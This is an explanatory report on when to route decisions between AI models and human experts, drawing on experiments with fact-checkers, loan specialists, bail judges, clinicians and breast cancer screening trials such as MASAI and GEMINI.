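An earlier study by Agarwal and a different team found the reverse in radiologists, who judged their own ability well but gave the model too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do but be more suspicious of outside advice. If so, claims clerks may not share the failings of online volunteers, though routing could help with either problem by removing the cases in which people wrongly overrule the model.

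People also made less effort when the model was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model put its probability at 100% than when it put it at 50%, though some of this gap may be because those statements were easier. When the probability was above 75%, people who saw the probability spent about seven seconds less per statement than people who did not.

The lost effort did little damage overall. The researchers estimated how often people would have been right from their own evidence alone, and this estimate was only 0.1 points lower on average when people saw the model's probability. On statements the model rated below 25%, the drop was 2.7 points. People worked for less than about an hour and earned money for each correct answer, so we can't tell from this experiment whether they would keep up their effort over months in a salaried job. If people had stopped trying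 when the model was confident, hiding some of its probabilities from them might have been better.

A designer could exaggerate the model's confidence so that people follow it more often. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of one such scheme, which would report 100% for any probability of at least 75% and 0% for any of 32% or less. If people believed these figures, accuracy would reach 74.7%, almost as high as with routing. Once people learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unaltered scores.

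### What happens with a better model

GPT-4o is now an old model. In an August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the best rule would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using web search. They combined the new model's probabilities for 5,000 statements with the V(x) curve from the first stage, without running a new experiment with people.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
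|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Person decides everything and sees the probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best routing rule | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The advantage of routing over the model alone falls from 2.3 points to 0.4 before rounding. People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but most of these are near the edge of the range routed to people, where a person is hardly more accurate than the model. If people decided everything with the model's advice, accuracy would now be 3.4 points lower than with the model alone.

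These estimates assume that people respond to a probability from the new model exactly as they did to one from GPT-4o. The answer key is also imperfect. When the researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors, 12 were due to wrong or ambiguous labels. An apparent gain of 0.4 points is small enough for such labels to matter.

Whether routing still helps as models improve depends on what people can add. In this case, the people were amateurs checking facts that a model with web search could look up itself. A claims clerk who can telephone a vet may keep an advantage over the model for longer.

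### When routing should lose

Routing can't improve accuracy if the person knows nothing that the model doesn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) studied a case like this in *Calibrated Coarsening*, where 150 loan specialists approved or denied simplified versions of real loan applications, with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct decision. Given the model's score, a specialist's own judgement did not help predict whether the applicant would repay.

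The best policy in such a setting is to let the model decide everything. But lenders often need a person to make the final decision, so Dreyfuss and Hoong looked for the best way to advise that person. Some specialists saw the model's score, while others saw only whether it was above or below 50%. The simpler signal made specialists 4 points more accurate than the full score did, and 6 points more accurate than no signal did. It also made them about 7% faster than the full score did.

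Giving people less information can help because they have less to misuse. Suppose a specialist accepts applicants who score 90% but wrongly rejects those who score 60% because their applications make her uneasy. If she sees only a "yes" for both groups, she can't tell them apart and may approve both. This works only if the cut-off is in the right place. A yes-or-no signal with a cut-off at 50% beat signals with cut-offs at 30% and 70%.

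The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the specialists who saw the full score and the best possible use of the information. The full gap was therefore about 10 points, and about 6 remained with the better signal. Since the specialists had nothing to add, letting the model decide alone could have closed the rest.

Routing also fails if the person and the model make mistakes on the same cases, such as the melanomas without pigment mentioned earlier, which both the doctor and the model might miss.

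In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of this overlap, which they measure as the share of the model's information that the person already has, from zero to one. They assume that people treat the model's advice as independent evidence even when it isn't. For example, a doctor who has read a blood test might become more certain after an AI system agrees with her, without realising that it relied on the same test.

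When the overlap is low, advice improves people's decisions even though they use it imperfectly. When it is moderate, advice from a weak model makes their decisions worse because they count the same evidence twice, and only a stronger model's advice helps enough to outweigh this. When it is high, advice is never the best option, and the organisation should switch directly from people alone to the model alone once the model is good enough. In all three cases, the model alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people get no better at using its advice.

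Amin and colleagues compare these arrangements for a whole task and do not consider routing individual cases. But an organisation could apply their reasoning to each type of case. An insurer might automate claims that depend entirely on the invoice, where the clerk and the software read the same document, and have clerks handle the claims that require a telephone call.

### Letting people choose

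An organisation can let people decide when to rely on the model instead of fixing a rule. The best-known experiment on this predates today's models. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) gave people and an AI system classification tasks on which the AI was better overall. Either the AI could pass cases to people, or people could pass cases to the AI. The combination beat the AI alone only when the AI delegated.

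According to an earlier working paper on the experiment, people delegated badly although they tried hard to follow a strategy the researchers gave them, so dislike of algorithms was not the reason. The AI, by contrast, gained from delegating even to people who performed poorly.

Fügener and colleagues blamed a lack of metaknowledge: people did not know which cases they were good at. To delegate well, a person has to compare her own chance of being right with the model's. Suppose that on a certain kind of claim the model is right 80% of the time, and a clerk is right 65% of the time but believes she is right 90%. She will keep the claim, even if told to keep only those on which she is better than the model. The fact-checkers who were certain and wrong would have had the same problem.

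An organisation can check a model's confidence scores against past results and correct them before it sets a threshold. Doing the same for a clerk's private feeling of certainty is much harder, and that feeling may vary from day to day. A more accurate model would not solve this problem, because the clerk is misjudging her own accuracy.

A later paper, *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), analyses what happens when a worker with limited time misjudges the AI while deciding how much effort to put into each project. If she overestimates it, she may cut her effort so far that, over some range, a more capable AI leads to worse results. If she underestimates it, results still improve with better AI, but more slowly. The analysis is a mathematical model without experimental data, so it shows that better AI can worsen results but not how often this happens.

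Experience does not always correct these beliefs. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. Coding tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on workers' impressions of when AI helps them.

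Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, consider whether AI should replace people on a task, assist them, or not be used. According to Qi and Wang, the paper shows that the best choice depends on how the abilities of people and AI complement each other. That supports dividing work by type of case, but it doesn't settle who should judge which type a case is.

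### Judges who override an algorithm

Experienced professionals might use discretion better than participants in an experiment, and US bail judges provide a test of this. They decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and by law they may consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court or commit a new crime. In many places an algorithm estimates this risk and recommends release or detention, but the judge can override it.

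*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied these overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. Releasing more people usually leads to more misconduct, so simply comparing misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges. The study instead compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, was compared with a policy of releasing the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest.

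The researchers could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate how similar people detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The later version of the paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* also reports that 90% did worse and 10% did better.

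The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people, but misconduct rates did not detectably improve.

Hiring shows a similar pattern to bail. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who more often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires. In these settings, a rule that barred overrides would probably have improved the average decision.

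People with discretion also respond to pressures unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

A recommendation can itself affect what a judge is willing to do. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared similar bail cases that, by a natural experiment, either came with a recommendation or came without one. In marginal cases, judges chose lenient bail 30–40% more often when the algorithm recommended it. As McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests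 that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge expects from a decision. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may expect more blame if it goes wrong than one who followed it. An organisation that calls its rule advisory may therefore get something closer to a fixed rule, at least in doubtful cases.

### The case for discretion

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it, and their decisions were fairer. They used the recorded facts in much the same way as their colleagues, so their advantage seems to have come from information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

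A rule that forbade overrides would lose this information. Routing keeps some of it, because people can use what they know on the cases they receive, but not on the automated ones. A clerk may know that a certain clinic has been issuing false invoices, but she can't act on it if the software pays the clinic's claims with 98% confidence and she never sees them.

Some private information can become part of the rule. A court could record defendants' financial resources, and an insurer could let clerks flag a suspicious clinic so that all its claims go to a person. Other information, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looks unwell, is harder to write down. Angelova and colleagues cite 2022 research in which physicians and their close relatives were less likely than others to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more about when the guidelines did not apply.

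One compromise is to allow overrides only by people who are good at them, but those people are hard to identify. The better judges were similar to the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants. A court would have to track the outcomes of each judge's decisions to identify the better judges.

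A fixed rule can also differ between people without letting them choose. The evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that separate thresholds for stronger and weaker fact-checkers would improve routing by at most 0.3 points when people saw the model's probability. Dreyfuss and Hoong predicted a gain of 2.5 points from choosing a different signal for each loan specialist. Their specialists varied a lot in how they responded to the model, so there was more for personal settings to correct.

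Any such scheme needs enough data on each person. Suppose an insurer lets clerks override the model and later learns who was right. A clerk who is right on 60 of 100 overrides looks skilled, since someone tossing a coin would do at least that well only about 3% of the time. But if 20 clerks toss coins, there is a 44% chance that at least one will reach 60. The insurer should test the clerks who seem skilled on a fresh set of claims before it lets them overrule the model.

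## What has routing achieved in breast cancer screening?

Breast cancer screening is a tougher test of routing than a short online experiment. From April 2021 to December 2022, Swedish researchers screened about 53,000 women under a fixed rule and another 53,000 in the usual way, then followed both groups for two years. Under the rule, radiologists made 44% fewer readings, and screening found more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. But the radiologists also saw the model's scores, so the trial tested routing and advice together.

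### Double reading and where a model can fit

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Each decides whether to clear the woman until her next screening or recall her for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where one or more radiologists make the final decision, often in a consensus meeting. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which double reading found 6–15% more cancers than single reading. Double reading also takes a lot of specialists' time, and nearly all the scans are normal. Ordinary screening in the Swedish trial found five cancers per 1,000 women.

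A programme can add a model in four main ways:

- It can use the model's score to sort scans into single or double reading.
- It can replace one of the two readers with the model, and ask another radiologist to arbitrate when the model and the remaining reader disagree.
- It can let the model clear the lowest-risk scans, which nobody then reads.
- It can keep both readers and use the model as an extra check on the scans they have cleared.

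In one of the four designs, the model clears some scans that no radiologist reads, so those cases are automated. In the other three, at least one radiologist reads every scan, and the rule determines how many radiologists read each one. Any of the four can also include advice, if radiologists see the model's scores or its marks on the image.

### The Swedish trial

The trial is called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In the AI group, a model called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About a tenth of examinations should have received each score, but only 7.2% received a 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. A computer assigned the women to groups at random, and the 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session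 to decide which group's examinations to read.

The workload and detection figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The two-year results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

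| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cases sent to a consensus meeting | 3.8% | 3.7% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of cancer-free women it cleared. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a woman has been cleared and before her next screening is due. Some grew after the scan, while others were visible on it but the readers missed them.

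The trial's main aim was to show that the new method was non-inferior on interval cancers, meaning that any increase over the old method stayed within a chosen margin. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, after weighing the cancers against the saving in work. In a group of this size, that would be about 19 extra cancers.

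AI-supported screening passed narrowly. Its rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the rate under double reading (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The data are therefore consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which is just inside the margin.

The same interval shows why the 12% fall in interval cancers (82 against 93) is weak evidence of an improvement. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 41% of the time. Some coverage treated the fall as established. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%, and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called it a clinically relevant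 improvement. The trial supports the narrower claim that the rule probably did not raise interval cancers by as much as a fifth.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. During screening and the following two years, doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers about equal in both. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation is that AI-supported screening found cancers that would otherwise have been found after the two years, or never. Early detection is valuable if a cancer is dangerous, but it leads to needless treatment if the cancer would never have caused harm.

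The types of cancer are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers of this kind. The next rounds of screening should show whether early detection leads to fewer advanced cancers.

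### Was it the routing or the advice?

Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score for every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, the model also marked suspicious areas on the image. The radiologists were told to read the scan before switching on the marks, and to recall women with roughly the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Lång and colleagues did this deliberately, "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk.

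MASAI therefore changed the number of readers, the information they had and their instructions all at once. No group of women had only the routing or only the advice, so we cannot tell from the trial how much each contributed.

Still, the rule and the advice probably had different effects. The rule removed the second radiologist from more than 90% of examinations, which accounts for almost all the saved readings. Fewer readings are unlikely to have uncovered 76 more cancers, so the advice is the more likely cause. A Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues discuss also suggests this. It kept both radiologists and showed them the model's output, and detection on mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women. But its comparison group came from past records, and it saved no readings.

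The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whose model scores were in the highest 1%, despite the instruction. The same advice might have produced more false alarms with a less experienced group.

The routing probably caused few cancers to be missed because the model put most of them in a small group. In the trial's first 40,000 AI-screened women, 208 of the 244 cancers found were among the 7.2% who scored 10. Radiologists found only 36 among the 36,815 women who scored 1 to 9. If a second reader had found 15% more in that lower-scoring group, the top of the range that Sharma and colleagues cite, nearly 37,000 extra readings would have found about five more cancers.

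Within the single-read group, the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7 had six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 readings. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women tested leaving such scans unread by radiologists, and compared this strategy with standard reading on every woman's scans. According to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower when the model cleared low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with its support. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that cancer detection rose by over 15% and recalls by around 14%. Because the radiologists had the model's support here too, the extra cancers are not evidence for routing alone.

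### Replacing a reader

Most studies of other designs are simulations. Researchers take old mammograms with known radiologists' decisions and later diagnoses, and calculate what would have happened if a model had replaced a radiologist. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, did this for 249,402 mammograms from a whole Danish region. The table shows the changes from ordinary double reading, in percentage points for sensitivity and arbitration.

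| Role of the model | Sensitivity | Arbitration | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the first reader | No clear change | +0.99 | −48.8% |
| Replaces the second reader | −1.58 | +1.22 | −48.7% |
| Decides the lowest- and highest-risk scans alone | +1.33 | −0.88 | −49.7% |

The second readers in this region were more experienced and more accurate than the first readers. Screening detected about 30 fewer of the 2,033 cancers when the model replaced the second readers, but no fewer when it replaced the first readers. An organisation that compares a model with its average employee could miss this difference.

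Sorting gave the best results. The model cleared the scans with the lowest scores and recalled the women with the highest, and two radiologists read the middle half. But Elhakim and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same mammograms on which they tested them, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. Danish guidelines also don't allow a screening programme to replace both readers with a model.

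Sharma and colleagues ran a similar simulation on 275,900 cases from the UK and Hungary, with a model called Mia as the second reader. Some of the researchers worked for Kheiron, which made Mia. Accuracy stayed within the study's 10% margin, although sensitivity in the UK fell from 86.1% to 83.9%. The share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

Arbitration rose because the model raised many more false alarms than the first radiologist. At the UK sites, it wrongly flagged just over 10% of the women without cancer, compared with 3–5% for the radiologist. Whenever the radiologist cleared a woman the model had flagged, somebody had to settle the disagreement.

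The simulation could not show how a real arbitrator would respond to the model. When the model disagreed with the first reader on a case that had never gone to arbitration, Sharma and colleagues used the original second reader's decision. That reader had agreed with the first, so the first reader's decision always stood in these cases. The model flagged 111 cancers that doctors had diagnosed only between screenings, but the simulated process caught just 27 of them. Real arbitrators might have caught more, or might have recalled more healthy women.

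A later British study used real arbitrators. It drew on old scans from 50,000 women, and 22 readers judged the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. The abstract on the Institut national du cancer website reports that replacing the second reader with AI was non-inferior in both sensitivity and specificity, within a 5% margin. The model and a radiologist needed a third expert more often than two radiologists did, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*, but total workload still fell.

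ScreenTrustCAD, a live Swedish trial, also replaced one of the two radiologists with AI and found 4% more cancers than double reading. This met the trial's test of non-inferiority. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging this result with MASAI's, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

### How arbitration eats into the savings

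In the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, radiologists doing double reading make 200 readings and settle 3.3 disagreements per 100 women. With the model as second reader, they make 100 readings and settle 12.3 disagreements. If settling a disagreement takes as long as an ordinary reading, the model cuts the total by 44.8%, from 203.3 readings' worth of work to 112.3. If it takes four times as long, the model cuts the total by only 30.0%, from 213.2 to 149.2. If three radiologists each spent four times as long as usual on every disagreement, the model would create slightly more work than it removed.

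The amount of arbitration depends heavily on the model's threshold. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screenings. In an Australian simulation, arbitration roughly quadrupled when a model replaced one reader, but only doubled with a stricter threshold. In ScreenTrustCAD, arbitration fell by 21%. A programme could avoid arbitration by recalling every woman whom either the model or the radiologist flagged, but in a German simulation this rule raised recalls from about 13% to 25%.

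Sorting scans into single or double reading largely avoids the problem. In MASAI, the model's assessment did not count as a reading, so no one had to settle disagreements between it and a radiologist, and the share of cases going to consensus meetings barely changed.

The UK's GEMINI study combined an extra check with a way to save work. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) followed 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen. Two people read each scan without seeing the model's output. If they cleared a woman whom the model had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her scan with the suspicious areas outlined. They reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 found by routine screening.

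These 11 cancers are a better measure of what the model added than MASAI's 76, because readers didn't see its output until after the routine decision. On its own, the extra check increased the workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. De Vries and colleagues therefore simulated a second change, in which the model replaced the second reader whenever both the model and the first reader classified a woman as clear. Together, the two changes would increase the number of cancers found by 10.4%, with about the same number of recalls.

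They would also cut human readings by 31% if one person carried out each extra check, by 25% if two people did, and by 19% if three did. These figures may overstate the work of checking, since about 90% of the checks took less than a minute. The increase in cancers found applies only to women whose scans the model could read, and it rejected about a tenth of scans. GEMINI has no figures yet for interval cancers, so nobody knows how many cancers both the readers and the model missed.

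### How much time would radiologists get back?

The 44% cut in readings may have saved less than 44% of radiologists' reading time, because the rule mostly removed second readings of lower-risk scans, which may be quicker to read than others. Lång and colleagues did not time the readings. They assumed a rate of 50 an hour and estimated that the cut for the first 80,000 women would save one radiologist 4.6 months.

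Reading screening mammograms is also a small part of radiologists' work. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports figures from all 16 breast centres in Norway. Radiologists there spent 6.5 person-years on these readings in 2024, or 9% of their total work. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 person-years, or 4.5% of the total.

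Even this saving would disappear if enough more women were recalled. Hovda and colleagues allowed an hour of a radiologist's time for each woman recalled and a minute for each reading. If recalls rose from 3.2% of women to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 person-years, more than the model had saved. By the same arithmetic, a rise to about 4.9% would cancel the saving. MASAI gives some reason for optimism, since its recall rate rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%.

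Extra arbitration could also cancel out the time saved. The Norwegian estimate allows 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time for each consensus case. If arbitration rose by nine cases per 100 women, as in the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, it would take 112 extra minutes, while the model would save only 100 minutes of reading. Hovda and colleagues deliberately rounded their times up. With the measured averages, the extra arbitration would take about 50 of the 68 minutes saved. They suggest that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers rather than saving time.

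### Why screening suits a fixed rule

Because screening normally used two readers per scan, MASAI could remove the second and still have a radiologist examine every scan. An insurer that has two clerks check each large claim could likewise drop the second clerk on claims that the model rates as safe. If only one clerk reads each claim, removing that clerk leaves the model to decide alone, which is a much bigger step. A US simulation reviewed by Sossavi and colleagues tested this step in a programme with one reader per scan. The model cleared 19% of the scans, and screening found 172 cancers instead of 173. This is encouraging, but it was a simulation at one hospital, and the result depended on the model being right about the scans that nobody read.

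It also helped that the model gave most of the cancers high scores. About 85% of those found in the first part of MASAI were in the 7.2% of examinations with the highest scores, so a second reader for that small group covered most of the risk. By contrast, the hardest tenth of the insurer's 1,000 claims contained only 40 of the model's 97 errors, so a rule that added a second look at those claims alone would miss the other 57.

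Researchers in Sweden's screening programme already had ways to tell if the rule was failing. They watched the recall rate throughout, because a fall could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. They also planned a safety check after 80,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if detection had dropped to three cancers per 1,000. Few insurers or courts have decided in advance what result would make them withdraw a rule.

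These safeguards don't guarantee the same result in other screening programmes. All the MASAI readings took place at one centre, with one AI model and one make of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. The UK's EDITH trial will compare several AI tools at 30 sites, according to MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*.

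In breast cancer screening, the truth about a case usually comes out, and this is the feature that is hardest to find elsewhere. A missed cancer that grows will probably lead to a diagnosis, and the researchers could find it in a cancer registry whether the rule had assigned one reader or two to the woman's mammogram. Even so, the final results came out more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. Courts and insurers often never learn that a detention or refusal was wrong. To measure the errors in its automated cases, an insurer would have to pay clerks to decide a random sample of them independently, including claims that the model was sure about.

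## Do people decide routed cases as well as the rule assumes?

Designers often test a routing rule by combining decisions that people and a model made separately on old cases. This works only if a person decides a deferred case as she would with no model in the workflow. The insurer's rule depends on the same assumption, and it stops saving money if the clerk's accuracy on hard claims falls from 85% to below 70%. Experiments have found that a deferral message changes people's decisions. It led hospital clinicians to miss more treatments, but it made people sorting wildlife photographs more accurate.

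### Clinicians treating respiratory failure

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician treated nine patients on paper, drawn from 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, a condition that leaves people severely short of breath. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each with its own standard treatment. A patient can have any combination of the three, so every case required three separate treatment decisions.

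Clinicians assessed the first three cases without a model. For the other six, a model used the patient's X-ray and records to score how likely each condition was. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw a version that replaced the misleading scores with the message "the model defers to you".

The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. They hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, with the correct ones making up about 11% of the hidden scores. No real system could do this, because it would need to know the answer in advance. But it let them measure how people respond to a deferral separately from whether the model defers on the right cases. The table covers the 28 predictions, out of 135, that the second version hid.

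| | No model | All predictions shown | Misleading predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Hiding the misleading predictions recovered less than half of the accuracy clinicians lost by seeing them. The remaining 7-point gap in accuracy could have been due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Clinicians missed about as many treatments when the model deferred as when it misled them. For these patients, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

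The diagnoses fit the assumption better. Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, was almost the same with deferrals as with no model. Clinicians missed more conditions with deferrals (46%, compared with 39%), but the difference was not statistically significant. They always did the cases without a model first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of any change from that baseline.

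Experience with AI may affect how well clinicians decide deferred cases. When the model deferred, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance. The experienced group was also older and had larger shares of men and of physicians, as opposed to nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

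Despite the extra missed treatments, hiding the misleading predictions was probably better than showing everything. On the other 107 predictions, most of them correct, treatment accuracy was 76% without the model, 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for those who saw some deferrals. Weighting the two sets by size, overall accuracy was about 73% without the model, 75% with everything shown and 77% with deferrals. A simulation would have predicted nearly 79% with deferrals if it assumed that clinicians would decide the deferred questions as they had without the model. A real system would probably fall short of 77%, because it would show some wrong predictions and hide more correct ones.

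### People looking for animals in photographs

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) asked 198 people online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. Heat and wind often trigger these cameras, so about seven in ten photographs are empty. The researchers' rule sent people only the 1% of photographs whose scores fell in a doubtful range. They estimated that this would cut a month's human sorting from about 302 hours to 3.

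Each person judged 80 photographs that the model had deferred, 20 with each of four messages. Each message mentioned the deferral, the model's prediction, both or neither. The researchers did not tell participants that the model had deferred on all 80.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% correct | About 56% correct |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% correct | About 59% correct |

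The two approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues reported. People were most accurate when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. Telling them this raised accuracy by 3.5 points over telling them nothing.

Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy because they followed it most when they were unsure. On photographs that the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. A wrong prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. A correct one raised it by only 5.1, because people already tended to agree with the model on the photographs it got right. The researchers had also chosen equal numbers of photographs that the model got right and wrong. The model was right on 57.7% of all the deferred photographs, so showing its predictions would do somewhat less harm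 in practice.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when told that the model had deferred, although they did not measure how long people spent on each photograph. If people did concentrate harder, the gain may not carry over to a real routing system. Each participant saw all four messages mixed together and could have saved effort on some photographs to spend on those marked as deferred. A reviewer who receives only deferred cases has no reason to treat any of them as special.

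### What people read into a deferral

The clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The researchers had tried to prevent this by requiring clinicians in the deferral group to choose the correct statement before continuing, which was that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it defers. Choosing it once may not have been enough to change how they read the message during a case.

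Another possible cause is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may readily think of heart failure as the explanation for a patient's breathlessness and give less thought to pneumonia.

People can reasonably treat a deferral as evidence about the case. Suppose 90% of all claims are valid, but only 60% of the claims that the model defers are. A clerk who receives a deferred claim should be more suspicious than usual, but she would be wrong to assume that it is probably invalid. To judge how suspicious to be, she needs to know roughly what share of deferred claims are valid, and she can't learn that from the message "the model defers to you".

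A deferral can also affect how people treat the model's advice on later cases. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For some participants, the adviser displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. The researchers then counted how often people switched to the adviser's choice on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

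Among people who rated their financial skills highly, the acceptance rate for advice was 53.3% if the adviser sometimes withheld it and 38.2% if the adviser always gave it. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could have been chance. The confident people also reported less mental effort when the adviser sometimes withheld advice. Both groups of confident people accepted advice at similar rates before the first recommendation was withheld. Afterwards, acceptance fell among those who always received advice and stayed roughly steady among the others. So an organisation that both routes cases and gives advice can't test the two features separately and add up the results.

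### Harder cases

A confidence threshold sends people the cases on which the model has low confidence, and these are often hard for people too. In the Serengeti project, individual volunteers were about 96% accurate on a broad set of photographs, while participants who judged deferred photographs with no message were 58% accurate. These were different people, and the researchers had picked an unusually high share of the model's mistakes, so the gap only roughly indicates how much accuracy falls on deferred cases. Still, a simulation that applied the 96% figure to deferred photographs would greatly overestimate people's accuracy.

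When the model's prediction was hidden, participants were right 66.3% of the time on deferred photographs that the model had classified correctly. On those it had misclassified, where a person's decision could correct an error, they were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

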